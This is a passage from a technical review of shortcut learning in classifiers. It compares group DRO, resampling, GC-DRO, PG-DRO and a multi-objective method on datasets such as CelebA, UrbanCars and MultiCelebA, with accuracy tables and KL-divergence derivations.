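Larger networks are not always worse, however. Alavi used standard training on six pretrained networks with the bird photographs that contain two shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy was 54.7% for the smallest, a ResNet-18, and 85.4% for the largest, a CLIP transformer. The networks also differed in architecture and pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Better pretrained features may increase the core feature's influence on the prediction by making birds easier to recognise, but even the largest network relied on the shortcuts.

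### Adversarial training and batch size

Adversarial training slightly alters each training input in the direction that most increases the model's loss, to make the model resist small manipulations. Earlier research found that it can increase reliance on spurious features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) show that it can either increase or decrease this reliance. They analyse a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, and measure each feature's separability, which is the distance between its two values relative to the random variation around them.

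Adversarial training with large perturbations that could change every coordinate by the same amount made the classifier rely more on whichever feature was easier to separate, plausibly because the same shift removes a larger share of a weak signal than of a strong one. When the spurious correlation was moderate, this training reduced reliance on the spurious feature across a wide range of conditions. When the correlation was very strong, it did so only if the core feature was easy to separate. Because adversarial training changes the weights themselves, it could strengthen one shortcut without removing another. The experiments used artificial data with a single shortcut, so they do not show how the increased reliance would be divided among several.

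The number of examples used for each update can also affect the weights. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, analyse a network with one core feature and one shortcut. In their theory, computing each update from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the core feature. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches also reduced reliance on colour. The voting rule does not account for this effect because, in the logistic case, it derives the weights only from how often each feature agrees with the label. It can therefore predict which groups lose a helpful vote more reliably than it can predict the size of each vote in a real network.

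## Which groups should training be balanced over?

Balancing the training data can keep a model from relying on a shortcut, but only if the chosen groups separate the examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label from those where it doesn't. Practitioners often balance over whatever groups have labels or differ in accuracy, such as men and women. Alloula and colleagues found that this practice did harm more often than not. Balancing over the spurious attribute and the label worked much better and also narrowed the gap between the subgroups.

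### An experiment with a known cause

The experiment uses three binary variables: the label $Y$, a spurious attribute $A$ and a subgroup $S$. The two labels are equally common in each subgroup. The attribute agrees with the label in 95% of training examples where $S=0$ and in 80% where $S=1$, a pattern modelled on the chest drains in men and women. In the test set, all eight combinations of $Y$, $A$ and $S$ are equally common, so neither the attribute nor the subgroup helps to predict the label.

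Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with these proportions. The last two columns show how accurate ordinarily trained models are on validation data that has the same correlations as the training data, and on the unbiased test set.

| Dataset | Label $Y$ | Attribute $A$ | Subgroup $S$ | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Even or odd | Black or white background | Red or green digit | 94.3% | 69.8% |
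| CheXpert X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 89.8% | 65.9% |
| CelebA portraits | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 95.4% | 86.5% |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | Toxic | Mentions gender | Mentions religion | 88.6% | 72.6% |

On the validation data, accuracy differed between the two subgroups by 3 to 12 percentage points. A classifier that used only the attribute would have a 15-point gap, because it would be right 95% of the time in one subgroup and 80% in the other. Someone who saw only the gap might well conclude that the network needed more training on the subgroup with lower accuracy.

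On the test set, the gap was 19 points for the digits and 5 for the X-rays, but less than 1 for the other two datasets. The attribute is equally useless in both subgroups of the test set, so a network that relied on it equally in both should have no gap. The large gap for the digits may mean that the network learned to rely on the background more for digits of one colour.

The comparison covers four training methods: group DRO, resampling, domain-independent training and CFair. Resampling draws from every group equally often. Domain-independent training uses a separate classifier for each group. CFair (conditional learning of fair representations) trains the network to represent examples with the same label similarly, whichever group they come from. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models, trying 15 groupings with group DRO and resampling and 12 with the other two methods.

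Group DRO and resampling can use groups defined by both attribute and label. The other two methods need both labels in every group, because a classifier trained on only one label cannot learn to tell the labels apart. For these methods, grouping by attribute alone serves the same purpose.

### Balancing over the subgroup or the attribute

The table shows the main results, averaged over group DRO and resampling and over all four datasets. Accuracy is for the weaker of the two subgroups on the unbiased test set.

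| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the weaker subgroup | Gap between subgroups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| $S$ | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| $S$ and $Y$ | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| $A$ | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| $Y$ | 69.6% | 7.7 |
| Four random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| $A$ and $Y$ | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| $A$ and $Y$, each group split at random | 77.8% | 4.1 |
| $A$ and $Y$, half the group labels wrong | 74.1% | 5.6 |
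| Aligned and conflicting examples | 77.2% | 4.0 |
| $Y$, $S$ and $A$ | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by attribute and label halved the gap between the subgroups, even though this grouping did not use $S$. Grouping by $S$ did not narrow the gap. The attribute caused the gap, so reducing the network's reliance on it helped. The network could still rely on the attribute when the subgroups had equal weight.

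Across the four methods, grouping by $S$ gave worse results than ordinary training in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. It made no difference in four, and the paper does not account for the other two. The harm was usually modest for group DRO and resampling. In the table, accuracy falls by 1.1 points, less than the standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and random groups do just as badly. The harm was much greater for CFair, whose AUROC on the digits fell by up to 0.14.

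Using random groups also hurt performance, which suggests that the drop has little to do with $S$ itself. The two subgroups were already the same size, so resampling over them gives the same mix of examples as ordinary training. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the mitigation methods are somewhat worse than ordinary training when the data are the same. They also tuned settings such as the learning rate for ordinary training, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage.

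Group DRO and resampling got worse once more than 10% of the labels for the attribute-and-label groups were wrong, but they still beat ordinary training. Outside the X-ray data, the other two methods often did worse than ordinary training at every level of group-label noise.

Splitting each group at random, which adds no information about the attribute, changed almost nothing. A more natural split of Civil Comments, which separated comments that mention men from those that mention another gender, also made almost no difference. Finer groups can still help, since splitting the attribute-and-label groups by $S$ gave the best results in the table.

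JTT, which repeats the examples an early network gets wrong, uses groups only to choose the final model, not for training. On the X-rays, its AUROC was 0.791 when Alloula and colleagues chose the model using either attribute and label or $S$. When they used all eight groups, it was 0.682, below the 0.740 of ordinary training. The best grouping for training is therefore not always the best for model selection, perhaps because the smallest validation groups contain too few images to give a reliable score.

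### How close reweighting can get to unbiased data

Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely reweighting the groups in each grouping can match the test distribution. Reweighting can make a whole group more or less common, but it cannot change the mix of examples inside a group, such as the ratio of aligned to conflicting examples.

They measure the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Let $p_j$ be the share of combination $j$ in the reweighted training data. Each of the eight combinations has a share of 1/8 in the unbiased data, so the divergence is

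$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{unbiased}} \,\|\, P_{\text{train}}) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\,\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

In the original training data, each aligned combination has a share of 23.75% in subgroup 0 and 20% in subgroup 1, while each conflicting combination has a share of 1.25% and 5%, respectively. The formula gives a divergence of 0.527 for these shares. The paper prints the formula with the two distributions swapped, which would give 0.344, but its published values match the version above with natural logarithms. Both versions rank the groupings in the same order when every group gets equal weight.

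Resampling over $S$, $A$, $Y$, or $S$ and $Y$ together leaves the divergence at 0.527, because the groups in each case are already equally common. Group DRO can weight groups unequally, but this doesn't help much either. Even with all the weight on subgroup 1, the attribute would still agree with the label 80% of the time. Balancing over $A$ and $Y$ together lowers the divergence to 0.113, and balancing over all three variables lowers it to zero.

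The same calculation shows why noisy group labels do limited damage. If half the group labels are wrong, and the wrong ones follow the original group shares, resampling produces an even mixture of the balanced and original data. The attribute agrees with the label in 69% of this mixture, compared with 87.5% of the original data, and the divergence is 0.189.

A standard inequality connects the divergence to accuracy:

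$$\text{error}_{\text{unbiased}} \le \text{error}_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}}$$

The inequality holds for either direction of the divergence. It limits the rise in error to at most 51 percentage points for the original data and 24 after balancing over attribute and label, though a particular network's error may rise by less.

Across the four datasets, the correlation between a lower divergence and a higher AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.97. It remained strong in a version of the digits where the attribute agreed with the label in 85% and 70% of cases instead of 95% and 80%. But most groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mainly confirms that groupings that separate aligned from conflicting examples work better than those that don't. It is weaker evidence that the exact value of the divergence matters.

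The analysis also assumes that the unbiased distribution is known and that the kind of examples within each of the eight combinations stays the same. In practice, practitioners usually don't know the unbiased distribution or whether the second assumption holds.

### What balancing over attribute and label leaves behind

The divergence of 0.113 comes from two correlations that remain inside the subgroups. Alloula and colleagues do not calculate these correlations, but both follow from the design. Out of 1,000 training examples, 875 would be aligned and 125 conflicting. Balancing over attribute and label gives each set half of the total weight, so it multiplies the weight of each aligned example by 500/875, or 0.57, and that of each conflicting example by 500/125, or 4.

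| Subgroup | Attribute and label | Examples before | Weighted examples after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agree | 475 | 271 |
| 0 | Conflict | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | Agree | 400 | 229 |
| 1 | Conflict | 100 | 400 |

The attribute now agrees with the label in exactly half of the weighted data overall, but in 271 of 371 weighted examples in subgroup 0 (73%) and 229 of 629 in subgroup 1 (36%). Balancing has weakened the correlation in subgroup 0 and reversed it in subgroup 1.

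Balancing over attribute and label removes the correlation in both subgroups only if it was equally strong in both. Here, the odds of agreement are 19 to 1 in subgroup 0, 4 to 1 in subgroup 1 and 7 to 1 overall. Balancing divides each subgroup's odds by the overall odds of 7, which gives 19/7 (2.7 to 1) in subgroup 0 and 4/7 (0.57 to 1) in subgroup 1. The correction is too small where the correlation is stronger than average and too large where it is weaker.

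This is a milder form of the reversed association that earlier let a classifier reach 90% accuracy without any core feature. A classifier that follows the attribute in subgroup 0 and does the opposite in subgroup 1 would be right on 671 of the 1,000 weighted examples, but on unbiased data it would be right half the time. According to Alloula and colleagues, balancing the attribute-and-label groups creates a correlation between $S$ and $Y$. More precisely, $S$ helps predict the label only when combined with the attribute.

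Balancing over all eight combinations removes this rule's advantage. It raised accuracy in the weaker subgroup from 77.9% to 79.2%, which is less than the variation between runs. The remaining correlations therefore seem to have done little harm, perhaps because the rule is right only 67% of the time and requires the network to combine two attributes. They could do more harm where the subgroups differ more strongly or the core feature is harder to recognise.

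### Groups that mix aligned and conflicting examples

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) showed in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* that group DRO can fail when its groups mix combinations of attribute and label. They call a partition clean if each group contains only one combination, and imperfect if it has mixed groups. No weighting of the groups in an imperfect partition can make all combinations equally common.

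One of their examples has two groups of equal size. With 100 examples in each, the counts could be:

| Attribute | Label | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 25 |

Group 2 contains all the examples with attribute 1 and label 0, which a network needs to learn that attribute 1 does not guarantee label 1. But giving group 2 more weight also gives more weight to examples with attribute 0 and label 0, and group 2 has no examples with attribute 0 and label 1. The attribute agrees with the label in 75% of the examples in each group, so it also agrees in 75% of any mixture of the two.

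The same problem arises in a version of CelebA that Zhou and colleagues split into two groups. The second group contains all 1,387 blond men, along with 1,387 dark-haired men and 48,749 dark-haired women. The dark-haired women get 35 times as much of the group's weight as the blond men, however much weight the group receives.

Their remedy, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), gives each example a weight of its own in addition to the weight of its group. Within each group, the examples with the highest losses receive more weight, up to a limit set by a parameter $\beta$. If a group has $n$ of the $N$ training examples, the share that receives the highest weight is

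$$\frac{\beta\,(N-n)}{N-\beta n}$$

This share is smaller for larger groups. For the mixed CelebA groups, Zhou and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which gives 3.4% of the first group and 7.1% of the second. That 7.1% is about 3,600 images, enough to include every blond man if their losses are among the highest in the group. The method updates the group weights at every step but the example weights only about once per pass through the data, since sorting all the losses is slow.

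The table shows worst-group accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues always measured on clean groups, merging some very small ones in the tweets dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, mixed groups | GC-DRO, clean groups | GC-DRO, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 77.8% | 75.3% |
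| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 57.3% | 48.4% |

With mixed groups, group DRO lost almost all of its advantage over ordinary training, while GC-DRO kept much of it. But GC-DRO lowered average accuracy from 95.9% to 89.3% on CelebA and from 79.7% to 72.0% on the tweets.

Zhou and colleagues designed the mixed groups for CelebA and MultiNLI to create a conflict, so the tweets are a more realistic test. The task is to classify them as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The mixed groups are the four varieties of English that an automatic classifier assigned, so balancing over them ignores the label. Resampling over these groups lowered worst-group accuracy to 26.1%, eight points below ordinary training, which supports Alloula and colleagues' warning. When an algorithm instead sorted the tweets into eight clusters by meaning, group DRO reached 32.8% and GC-DRO 45.1%.

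GC-DRO still depends on some good group labels, because Zhou and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on clean validation groups. It also assumes that high losses identify conflicting examples, but mislabelled or blurred examples have high losses too, and the method may give them extra weight.

### Uncertain group membership

Sometimes the right attribute is known but its value is unclear for a particular example. Some Waterbirds photographs, for instance, show both land and water. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let such a picture belong partly to each group. Their method, PG-DRO, first trains a classifier to predict the attribute from a small labelled sample. It then uses the predicted probabilities to calculate the loss of each group:

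$$L_g = \frac{\sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i p_{ig}}$$

Here $p_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\ell_i$ is its loss. If a landbird's background is judged 60% likely to be water, the picture counts with weight 0.6 in the group of landbirds on water and 0.4 in the group of landbirds on land. Ordinary group DRO would assign it entirely to the first group. Training is otherwise the same as in group DRO, apart from a small adjustment for group size.

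To isolate the effect of the probabilities, Ghosal and Li used the same attribute predictions both as probabilities and as definite assignments. Probabilities gave higher worst-group accuracy in nine of ten comparisons on Waterbirds and CelebA, by 1 to 3 percentage points, and tied in the other. With attribute labels for only 988 images, 5% of CelebA's validation set, PG-DRO reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO reached 88.7% with labels for all 182,637 training and validation images. The difference between the two methods is within the usual variation between runs.

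These tests keep the examples within each group similar between training and test. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) also changed the examples in the smallest group. In their version of Civil Comments, toxic comments that mention Black people never mention white people in training but always do in the test set. PG-DRO's worst-group accuracy on this version was 16.1%, compared with 36.8% for ordinary training. PG-DRO still did far better than ordinary training on similarly altered versions of CelebA and coloured digits.

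Shen and colleagues adjust the group predictor to give the resulting classifier a low worst-group loss on a small labelled validation set, rather than to identify the attribute correctly. They also keep the predicted group sizes close to the known ones. This method raised worst-group accuracy on the altered Civil Comments to 68.2%. Training groups can therefore be useful without matching the true attribute exactly, but someone still has to choose the attribute and label it for the validation examples.

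### When the cause is unknown

This advice is hard to apply because the cause of a disparity is seldom known or labelled. Alloula and colleagues knew which attribute to balance over because they had created the correlation themselves. They acknowledge this and advise people who have no idea whether their group labels relate to the bias not to use mitigation.

For group DRO and resampling, that advice seems somewhat too strict. In the experiment, balancing over useless groups lowered performance by about one percentage point on average, while balancing over the right groups raised it by seven to nine. A method like CFair carries more risk. Balancing can also do more harm when it requires discarding data, which wasn't necessary for subgroups that were already equal in size.

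Looking for the groups with the largest disparities doesn't solve the problem, because a person still has to work out why the model fails on them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to find subgroups among medical images. The share of disease cases that the model detected ranged from 10% to 98% across these subgroups, a wider spread than across groups defined by recorded information such as race. Some of this spread is expected, because small subgroups vary by chance. In one subgroup, the model diagnosed an enlarged heart in almost everyone.

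Poor performance on a subgroup also does not mean that more of its data would help. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) increased subgroups' share of the fine-tuning data. Performance did not necessarily improve on subgroups that had been rare in pretraining, had poor initial results or had very unequal class sizes. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the pretraining data in one X-ray collection, yet the model's loss on them did not fall when their share of the fine-tuning data rose.

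Testing a suspected cause takes much less work than labelling it throughout the training data. Olesen and colleagues' test for chest drains, for example, needed drain labels only for the test images. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes shortcut testing, which trains a network on several tasks together to assess whether a shortcut contributes to a gap. Once a test has confirmed the cause, a few hundred or thousand labels may be enough to estimate the remaining labels, since resampling and group DRO tolerate some labelling errors. The objection is therefore strongest when nobody suspects the right attribute.

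Balancing over one spuriously correlated attribute may not be enough if there are others. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, added a red or blue strip to images of digits so that its colour was correlated with the label. Balancing over colour and label raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. When the position of a green cross was also correlated with the label, the same balancing gave only 55.5%.

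They also propose a test for such a missing attribute, which adds a penalty that makes the predictions for each label similar whatever the value of the known attribute. If that attribute is the only spurious one, the penalty should do little harm. If another attribute is correlated with both it and the label, the penalty can push the network towards the other attribute. Worst-group accuracy then drops sharply, and in the digits with the cross it fell to chance.

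On CelebA, balancing over hair colour and gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Training with the penalty on the original data gave only 14.6%, which Schrouff and colleagues take as a sign that another attribute was involved. The evidence is indirect, because they found no other attribute strongly correlated with hair colour in the balanced data. They suggest that several weak correlations may have combined, or that the responsible attribute has no label.

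Balancing over the right attribute can also do harm when the input determines the label instead of the other way round. Schrouff and colleagues use the example of product reviews, where the text influences whether readers find a review helpful. Suppose that a review can get a "helpful" vote because of its content or because of something associated with a marker word. Helpful reviews without the marker will then tend to have better content than those with it. Balancing over marker and label keeps this pattern, so the marker becomes correlated with the content. In their experiment, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%, but the model did not make the best use of the text. A penalty that made predictions independent of the marker worked better on the original data than on the balanced data.

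*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that every mitigation method makes assumptions about how the data arose, and that different causes of bias may need different remedies. Balancing over men and women, for example, assumes that the number of examples from each sex causes the gap.

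## Can training protect every group when all the attributes are labelled?

Labels for every spurious attribute prevent a method from missing a shortcut, but they don't add training examples. Examples that conflict with every shortcut are the rarest, and each additional attribute makes them rarer. Still, methods that use all the labels have raised accuracy on these examples from 28% to 89% on UrbanCars and from 19% to 83% on a dataset of faces. None of these methods can help a group that has no training examples.

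### How quickly groups shrink

With $k$ two-valued attributes and two labels, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. If each attribute agrees with the label in 95% of images, and the attributes are independent given the label, the share of images in which every attribute conflicts with the label is $0.05^k$. The table applies this to a random training set the size of UrbanCars, with 4,000 images for each label.

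| Attributes | Groups | Share of images where all conflict | Expected number per label | Chance of having none for a given label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 200 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0125% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 4 | 32 | 0.000625% | 0.025 | 98% |

Getting ten fully conflicting images per label, on average, takes 8,000 images with two attributes, 160,000 with three and 3.2 million with four. Each additional attribute multiplies the number needed by 20.

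Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, ran into the same problem with real photographs. They built the MultiCelebA dataset from CelebA portraits, with high or low cheekbones as the label and gender and age as the spurious attributes. They discarded images until each attribute agreed with the label in 95.3% of the remaining 66,952.

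| What conflicts with the label | High cheekbones | Low cheekbones |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44,582 young women | 16,220 older men |
| Age only | 2,200 older women | 800 young men |
| Gender only | 2,200 young men | 800 older women |
| Both | 110 older men | 40 young women |

Only 150 images (0.22%) conflict with both attributes. Adding a third attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, leaves about 47 images (0.07%) that conflict with all three.

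The few images where both attributes conflict with the label may be the only evidence against a rule that combines shortcuts. Suppose a network classifies UrbanCars images by background and object when the two agree, and uses the car itself only when they disagree. If it recognises cars perfectly, it misclassifies only the 20 of 8,000 training images where both attributes conflict with the label. Ordinary training produced something close to this rule, with far lower accuracy when both attributes conflicted than when only one did.

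### Why large networks memorise small groups

As with a single spurious attribute, a large network can memorise the 20 fully conflicting images in UrbanCars and keep using background and object to classify the rest. Its training loss on this group then falls almost to zero, but it still misclassifies most new images from the group.

Group DRO makes memorisation easier because it draws from every group equally often. On MultiCelebA, it would draw each of the 40 young women with low cheekbones about 1,100 times as often as each of the 44,582 young women with high cheekbones. It then reduces the memorised group's relative weight, because it gives more weight to groups with higher training loss. If a memorised group with a loss of 0.01 and another group with a loss of 0.3 start with equal weight, and the step size is 0.01, the memorised group has $e^{-2.9}$, or about 5.5%, of the other group's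 weight after 1,000 draws from each. Kim and colleagues observed that group DRO gave less and less weight to both fully conflicting groups on MultiCelebA.

If the network memorises the whole training set, every group loss is close to zero, and the model is nearly optimal for both group DRO and ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found this on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, where ordinary training with the usual settings reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst training group in each. Group DRO and ordinary training both did badly on the worst test group.

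Their remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. On CelebA, they made the penalty on squared weights 1,000 times as large as usual. Ordinary training then fit the smallest groups poorly, with 40.4% accuracy on the worst training group and 37.8% on the worst test group, compared with 93.4% and 86.7% for group DRO. Stopping after one pass through the data worked about as well for group DRO, which reached 88.3% on the worst test group, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, a larger penalty did not help, but group DRO reached 77.7% with early stopping, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training.

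Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise less well. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that depends on its number of training examples $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

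Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The best value on Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is 0.23 below the other's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 points on CelebA. A value of 4 overcompensated, improving results for the small groups but worsening them for the large ones.

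The smallest group in these experiments had 56 examples. Kim and colleagues report that a strong penalty worked less well with several spurious attributes, and they attribute this to the extremely small size of the fully conflicting groups. The size of the groups may matter more than their number. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes that were not spurious, such as glasses and an oval face. Group DRO with the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used those four. The loss could come from the extra groups or from the imperfect substitute for gender, since the test changed both.

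### UrbanCars with both attributes labelled

Li and colleagues gave four methods the labels for both background and object. The table shows accuracies calculated from the gaps they reported. The last column is the average over the four combinations of agreement and conflict, weighted equally. The figure it uses for fully aligned images was calculated from the others.

| Method | Groups weighted as in training | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict | All four combinations equal |
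|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% | 74.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| Domain-independent training | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| Subsampling | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% | 74.3% |

All four methods narrowed all three gaps, but a narrower gap does not always mean higher accuracy. When only the background conflicted, group DRO was slightly less accurate than ordinary training (80.7% against 82.3%). Its gap was narrower because its accuracy on the training mix fell by six points.

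Subsampling shows most clearly how discarding data can hurt accuracy. The smallest groups have ten images each, so balancing all eight groups leaves 80 of the original 8,000 images. Compared with ordinary training, the resulting network more than doubled accuracy on fully conflicting images but was less accurate on the equal mix, because it had too few images to learn about cars.

Last-layer retraining uses the same 80 images but keeps the features from ordinary training. A ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 features, so many different final layers can fit 80 images perfectly, including some that still rely on the background. This may explain why the method raised accuracy on fully conflicting images by only 16 points. It also lost eight points on the training mix and did no better than ordinary training on the equal mix.

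Domain-independent training did best, with similar accuracy whichever attributes conflicted. It uses all 8,000 images and, with both labels, has one classifier for each of the four combinations of background and object. Neither attribute varies within a combination, so neither can help a classifier tell the cars apart. The two mixed combinations (an urban background with a country object, and the reverse) each have 190 urban and 190 country cars. The two matching combinations each have 3,610 cars of one type and ten of the other, which biases each classifier towards the common type. The original method adds the classifiers' scores at test time, so these two opposite biases should largely cancel.

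This lowered accuracy on the training mix by 8.6 points. Some loss is unavoidable once the model no longer uses background and object to correct mistakes about cars. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the group shares are to change. If they stay as they were in training, ordinary training remains the most accurate of the five.

The experiment was easier than most real applications in one respect. Li and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking the worst-group accuracy on 500 validation images, split equally among all eight groups. About 125 of these images conflict with both attributes, six times as many as in the training set. A random sample of 500 images from data like the training set would contain one or two, too few to guide the decision.

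### How the multi-objective method works

Kim and colleagues propose giving memorised groups more weight instead of less. Their method treats each group's loss as a separate objective and searches for a model that performs well on all of them.

The first step is to group examples by whether each attribute agrees with the label. An attribute value agrees if it is the most common one for that label. Two attributes give four groups: both agree, only the first agrees, only the second agrees, or neither does. Each group contains every label, so $k$ attributes give $2^k$ groups instead of at least $2^{k+1}$. In MultiCelebA, 73% of the people in each of the four groups have high cheekbones, so giving the groups equal weight makes each attribute independent of the label.

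The second step compares the groups' gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. If a network relies more on gender, its loss falls in the groups where gender agrees with the label and rises in those where gender conflicts with it, whereas learning more about cheekbones can lower the loss in every group. Conflict between the gradients therefore suggests that the network relies on a shortcut.

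A model with two parameters illustrates this. The first parameter controls reliance on the core feature, and the second controls reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the step that most reduces the loss is (1, 1) for the aligned group and (1, −1) for the conflicting group. If 95% of the examples are aligned, ordinary training takes the average step (1, 0.9), which increases reliance on both features. If the groups are weighted equally, the average step is (1, 0), so reliance on the shortcut stays the same.

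The third step is to choose the weights. A model is Pareto optimal if no group's loss can fall without another's rising. Finding such a model is intractable for a neural network, so the method aims for a weaker condition, Pareto stationarity. This requires weights $p_g$, nonnegative and adding up to one, for which the gradients cancel:

$$\sum_g p_g \nabla L_g(\theta) = 0$$

An existing algorithm, multiple-gradient descent, picks the group weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible and takes a step with them. In the example above, it would choose equal weights. If the network has partly memorised the conflicting group, that group's gradient is smaller. If its step is (0.5, −0.5), the algorithm gives the group 80% of the weight and the combined step is (0.6, −0.2), so training now reduces reliance on the shortcut. The algorithm gives more weight to groups with small gradients,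 whereas group DRO gives less weight to groups with low loss.

Kim and colleagues combine this idea with a second term. The network's parameters minimise the weighted loss $\sum_g p_g L_g$, while the weights minimise

$$\sum_g p_g L_g(\theta) + \lambda \left\lVert \sum_g p_g \nabla L_g(\theta) \right\rVert^2$$

On MultiCelebA, the training loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch with equally many images from each of the four groups.
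2. Calculate the loss of each group and move the network's parameters to reduce the weighted sum.
3. After every tenth step, calculate each group's gradient separately and adjust the weights to reduce the expression above.
4. At the same time, increase $\lambda$, which starts at zero, in proportion to the squared length of the combined gradient.

Since a squared length is never negative, $\lambda$ never falls, so cancelling the gradients becomes more important as training goes on.

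The left-hand term of the expression is surprising because choosing weights to minimise the weighted loss shifts weight towards the groups with the lowest training loss. Kim and colleagues argue that this is right when there are several spurious attributes, because the network has then memorised the group with the lowest training loss and will do worst on it in testing. This assumption could fail if a large group is easy to learn, or if a small group is hard to memorise.

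Their own experiments suggest that this term contributes little. The table shows accuracy on MultiCelebA for different ways of setting the weights.

| Weights | Both attributes conflict | Average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Minimise the weighted loss only | 78.0% | 77.3% |
| Minimise the combined gradient only | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Both terms | 82.6% | 82.9% |

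Almost all of the improvement comes from the gradient term. The full method varied less between runs on fully conflicting images, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points instead of 3.2, though each figure comes from only three runs.

The grouping also matters. With the usual eight groups of label and attributes, the method reached only 78.5% on fully conflicting images. But the new grouping cannot explain the improvement by itself, because group DRO fell from 74.6% to 71.8% when it used the four agreement groups.

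The method needs a separate gradient for each group. With two attributes, updating the weights every ten steps adds an average of 0.4 gradient calculations per step. Each further binary attribute doubles the number of groups, and therefore the added calculations, which would reach about 100 per step with ten attributes.

### Results on faces and digits

The main comparison on MultiCelebA uses a ResNet-18. The last four columns average the two labels equally within each combination, so the training-mix figure can be higher than all four.

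| Method | Groups weighted as in training | Neither conflicts | Only age conflicts | Only gender conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 85.5% | 91.3% | 83.6% | 46.7% | 28.5% |
| Group DRO | 83.5% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Subsampling | 80.3% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Upweighting | 83.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 78.7% |
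| Multi-objective method | 84.3% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% |

On fully conflicting images, the multi-objective method beat group DRO by eight points without losing accuracy elsewhere. On the training mix, it was much less accurate than ordinary training, as were most of the other methods. Subsampling did far better here than on UrbanCars, probably because the smallest group has 40 images instead of ten.

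Upweighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. It did better than group DRO, which fits the memorisation account, since fixed weights cannot shrink when a group's training loss falls. With fewer groups, Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO did slightly better than a similar baseline on Waterbirds and CelebA, and much better on MultiNLI. They also proved that, for convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as the worst-case objective. This need not hold for neural networks, and even where such weights exist, they may not be inversely proportional to group size.

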